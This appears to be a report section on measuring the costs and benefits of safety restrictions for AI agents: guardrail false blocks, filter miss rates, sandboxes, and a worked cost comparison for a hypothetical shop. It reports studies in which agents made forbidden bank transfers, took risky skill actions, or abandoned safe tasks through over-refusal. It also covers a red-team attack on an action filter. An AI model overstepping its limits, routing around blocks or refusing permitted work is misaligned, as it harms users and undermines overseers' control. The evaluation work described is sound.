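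*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for robot-like agents on safe tasks. False blocks largely explain the lost work. One agent completed 61.9% of the tasks with no guardrail, 59.2% with a guardrail that wrongly flagged 2.7% of them, and 45.2% with one that wrongly flagged 26.8%. Delay varied much more than completion did. With the three slowest guardrails, tasks took about 5, 15 and 20 times as long. A slow check may be acceptable for an overnight job but useless to an engineer whose site is down.

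The number of permission prompts is a poor measure of reviewer time. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The remaining 16% may take the longest to read and include most of the dangerous actions, because an agent usually has to ask before it accesses anything outside the sandbox.

### When doing nothing looks safest

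Counting only harm gives a perfect score to an agent that refuses everything, and would also favour guards like TS-Guard in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) address this in *AURA-Eval* with pairs of nearly identical situations. They took 157 records of agents at work, cut each off before a risky decision, and varied the details to produce 1,249 test items. The model under test writes the agent's next thought and action. In one situation in each pair, the agent can do what the user asked without causing harm, while in the other it cannot and should warn, ask, suggest an alternative or refuse.

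The shop could build a pair around a request to free up space on a full server. In the first version, the server holds old log files and customer backups, so the agent can delete the logs. In the second, it holds only the backups.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe path exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

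An agent that always refused would score zero in both columns. Shang and colleagues therefore also record whether the agent complied, asked for confirmation, proposed an alternative or refused. When a safe path existed, models tuned for safety refused more often than other open-weight models, so they were over-refusing. For the shop, a good restriction would reduce unsafe actions when no safe path exists and still let the agent finish the job when one does.

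In the same experiment, 45 of 86 cases that a model had first handled safely became unsafe when the researchers removed the review before the action. Some would probably have changed anyway, since increasing the number of people affected changed 14 of 78. But the gap is large enough that the shop should not assume its agent will attempt harmful actions at the same rate after it replaces approval prompts.

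Language models judged the AURA-Eval results and agreed with people on only 66 of the 84 actions checked, so small differences between models mean little. AURA-Eval also ends after a single decision, so it cannot show what an agent does after a denial.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillRisk*, follow whole tasks instead. They collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and paired each with a harmless request that the agent could complete safely. They sort each run into one of five outcomes:

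- The agent takes the risky action without noticing the risk.
- It notices the risk but takes the action anyway.
- It warns the user, avoids the action and abandons the task.
- It warns the user, avoids the action and finishes the task another way.
- It finishes safely but never mentions the risk.

The fourth outcome is the best. The fifth causes no harm in that run, but it leaves the user with a dangerous skill installed. The table counts both as "finished safely". The remaining runs failed for technical reasons.

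| System | Unsafe | Abandoned after a warning | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 0% | 80.6% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1% | 21.7% | 58.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 38.4% | 41.1% |

The three systems are nearly tied on harm, but Codex safely finished about twice as many tasks as Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Abandoning a task can be reasonable, since 139 of the skills were outright malicious and some users would rather stop and investigate. Sonnet 4.6 ranks first of all the systems on the study's summary score, which combines avoiding unsafe actions with warning the user but doesn't count whether the agent finished the task.

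Liu and colleagues also tested a protective skill that tells the agent how to recognise these risks. When the agent could choose whether to read it, the average unsafe rate across four models was 31%. Loading it every time lowered the rate to 18%, but raised over-blocking on 40 harmless skills from 1.9% to 22.5%. If 1 skill in 100 is risky, always loading it would cause about 160 extra false blocks for each unsafe run prevented. The benefit may be overstated, because the researchers designed the skill around the benchmark's attack categories.

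### Attempted and completed violations

An agent attempts a violation when it requests a forbidden action, and completes it when the action takes effect. Completed violations measure the harm done while a restriction works. Attempts give some idea of what would happen if the restriction failed, as the network seal did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) studied this difference in a simulated bank. The bank banned transfers above $1,000 and any attempt to get around the limit. Two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, each handled 50 requests of five kinds under three conditions, for 1,500 runs in total. In the first, the model could only give advice. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and software blocked forbidden transfers. In the third, it had the same tool, but the software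 recorded forbidden transfers and let them through.

| Kind of request | Llama violations with tools | Mistral violations with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous, such as an "internal adjustment" | 85% | 76% |
| Requiring arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claiming special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Presented as an emergency | 12% | 18% |

These figures combine attempts and completed violations. Without tools, Llama never advised breaking the rule, and Mistral did so in at most 18% of requests of any one kind. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap between chat and tool use. The study covers only one task and uses requests designed to put the models under strain, so its rates can't be used to estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use.

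For Llama's arithmetic requests, Yu and colleagues report attempts in 82% of cases and completed violations in 41%, and conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe attempts. The design cannot support this conclusion, because the attempt figure comes from the condition where software blocked every violation, and the completed-violation figure comes from the one where it blocked none.

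The halving may just be an effect of the denominator. The paper gives the group size as 100, which would be 50 runs from each of the two conditions with tools. If Llama tried to break the rule in 41 of the 50 runs in each condition, it made 82 attempts in 100 runs. The 41 that went through in the unblocked condition would be 41% of the 100 runs, even though nothing was blocked in that condition.

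A clearer test would report attempts and completed violations separately for each condition. In the shop, a rise in attempts after the filter goes live might mean the agent is retrying or looking for another route. The shop should count affected runs as well as individual denials. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents, an enforced rule stopped one agent seven times within a single step, which could be mistaken for seven incidents in a log.

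### How much a small test can show

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, which corresponds to about 9 misses. Another 52 cases might easily have produced 6 or 13. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible true rates:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 9/52, or 0.173, n is 52, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The midpoint of the interval is (0.173 + 0.037) ÷ 1.074, or 0.196. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.00275 + 0.00036) ÷ 1.074, or 0.102. The interval runs from about 9% to 30%. If the shop's agents attempt 10 harmful actions a month, the filter might miss between about one and three of them on average.

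The false-block rate is much more certain because it comes from 10,000 calls, where about 40 false blocks give an interval of 0.3% to 0.5%. This imbalance is common because companies have plenty of harmless actions to test and few harmful ones. Estimating a miss rate of 17% to within 5 points would take about 220 harmful cases. Distinguishing a filter that misses 17% from one that misses 10% would take about 370 cases for each filter, if the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many real cases, so most need artificial ones, which may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

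A test that finds no false blocks also leaves some doubt about the true rate. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calculates that the rate could still be as high as about 0.04% after 10,000 samples with no false blocks. At a million calls a month, that would be nearly 400 false blocks each month.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. The 160 inputs in *Same Operation, Different Permission* came from only 40 scenarios, each with four versions of what the user had authorised. The 720 attacks in Anthropic's commissioned test were 72 scenarios repeated ten times. With 720 independent attacks, zero successes would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.5%. If all ten repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 5%.

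When violations are rare, it is hard to show that a tighter restriction prevents them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents without the enforced rule crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs under neutral instructions, which is consistent with a true rate between 3% and 16%. The study's analysis code, which the researchers had finalized in advance, returned "no verdict" throughout.

### A worked comparison for the shop

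Suppose the shop's agent carries out 50 repairs a month with 200 tool calls each, and 10 of the 10,000 calls are harmful. A false block costs five minutes. The shop has backups, so a harmful action that reaches the live systems costs four hours. The three options then depend on these assumptions:

- Approval prompts: the engineer turns prompts off for a quarter of the work, which is where this option's displaced risk lies. For the rest, each prompt takes 16 seconds. The engineer stops 13.6% of harmful calls and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones.
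- Filter: it has auto mode's published error rates of 17% and 0.4%. The engineer spends two minutes on each blocked call and two hours a month on the rules. One in ten blocked harmful actions happens anyway by another route.
- Sandbox: the agent works on a sealed copy of the shop. The engineer spends 20 minutes checking each repair and moving it to the live servers, and ten hours a month maintaining the copy. Five repairs fail on the live site because the copy differs from it, at an hour each. One harmful change a month still reaches the live systems because the engineer makes it by hand.

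The last five columns are in hours per month.

| | Harmful actions that get through | Harm | Review | Lost work | Upkeep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | 9.0 | 36 | 33 | 6 | 0 | 75 |
| Filter | 2.5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Sandbox | 1.0 | 4 | 17 | 5 | 10 | 36 |

The sandbox prevents the most harm, but the filter is the better choice because the sandbox's extra protection takes more time than it saves. This is still true at a miss rate of 30%, the top of the interval, where the filter's total is only 22 hours. At 70%, roughly the miss rate Ji and colleagues found for vague requests that auto mode reviewed, the filter's total would equal the sandbox's before counting the extra false blocks in their test.

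Now suppose the shop has no backup of its customer database, and 1 in 50 harmful calls would delete the database. Rebuilding the records would take 2,000 hours, so the average harm rises from 4 hours to about 44. Every other assumption stays the same.

| | Total with a backup | Total without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | 75 | 434 |
| Filter | 17 | 118 |
| Sandbox | 36 | 76 |
| Approval prompts with an ideal reviewer | 44 | 44 |

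The sandbox is now the best option. It overtakes the filter once the average harmful action sets a team back by more than about 16 hours. The last row is for an imaginary engineer who answers every prompt in 16 seconds and is never wrong. If a team with no backup used that row to predict how approval prompts would perform, it would choose them, even though they are by far the worst option with a real engineer.

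The table also suggests that a nightly backup would be better than any of the three, since it would lower the best available total from 76 hours to 17 without restricting the agent. Until the shop has a backup, it might prefer the sandbox even if the filter were slightly better on average, because it could survive many slow weeks but perhaps not the loss of its records.

### After the restriction goes live

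Before enforcing a new filter, a company can have it only record what it would have blocked, while the existing restriction stays in force. This measures the false-block rate on the company's real work without interrupting anyone. The test can't show how the agent or the engineer would respond to a block, so it misses whether they would recover from it and whether the risk would move elsewhere.

The next stage is to enforce the filter on a small part of the work. Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages, starting with a research preview on its Team plan. When it became the default on several plans, it stayed optional for large organisations so that their administrators could review the change. A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad filter, but early adopters may differ from everyone else. The shop could learn more by choosing at random which repairs run with the filter, then comparing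 how long repairs take and what goes wrong with and without it.

Once the filter is blocking actions, someone has to check whether the blocks were right. A denial rate alone can't show this, since 40 of the shop's 48 or so blocked calls each month are harmless. So the denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which Anthropic cites as evidence, don't by themselves show that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The shop should also review a sample of the calls the filter allowed, since any harmful calls it missed won't be in the list of blocked ones.

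A repaired filter should be tested on attacks that its developers have not studied. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the filter, Apollo tested it on a separate set that Anthropic had not seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before the changes, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic does not report how the changes affected false blocks.

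The shop also needs a way to decide when to remove a rule. Suppose two of its rules each cause 30 false blocks a month, which waste two and a half hours of work, and neither has stopped anything harmful in a year. One prevents restarts of test servers. A wrong restart wastes 20 minutes, so the rule would have to prevent seven or eight a month to save as much time as it wastes, and the shop should drop it. The other prevents deletion of the customer database, which has no backup. That rule is worth keeping if it prevents one deletion in 67 years, so a year without stopping one is no reason to remove it. The shop could make it narrower, or remove it once another restriction prevents the same deletion. Before removing any rule, the shop can switch it back to recording only and see what it would have blocked.

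### What the May 2026 government guidance asks for

On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the official text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

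Much of the advice resembles the practice above. Organisations should introduce agents in phases, starting with little access and autonomy, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them. Agents should stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. High-impact actions need human approval, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The guidance also recommends regularly testing whether agents can bypass their safeguards, and prioritising the review of cases where a guardrail triggers or a reviewer denies an action.

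The document does not recommend measuring false blocks, reviewer time or delay. Its section on performance monitoring treats poor performance mainly as a possible sign that someone has compromised the agent. It recommends that, until security practices mature, organisations put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". That is a defensible priority for critical infrastructure and defence, where one failure can outweigh many lost hours. But to choose between two controls that contain the risk equally well, an organisation still needs to know how many false blocks and how much reviewer time and delay each one causes.

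One of the guidance's scenarios shows how friction can weaken security. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access "to reduce friction", and an attacker later uses that access to change contracts and approve payments. Measuring the friction might have revealed the pressure to loosen controls before someone gave in to it. Organisations could start with the reviews of triggered guardrails that the guidance already requests, if reviewers also recorded whether each block was right and how much time it took up.
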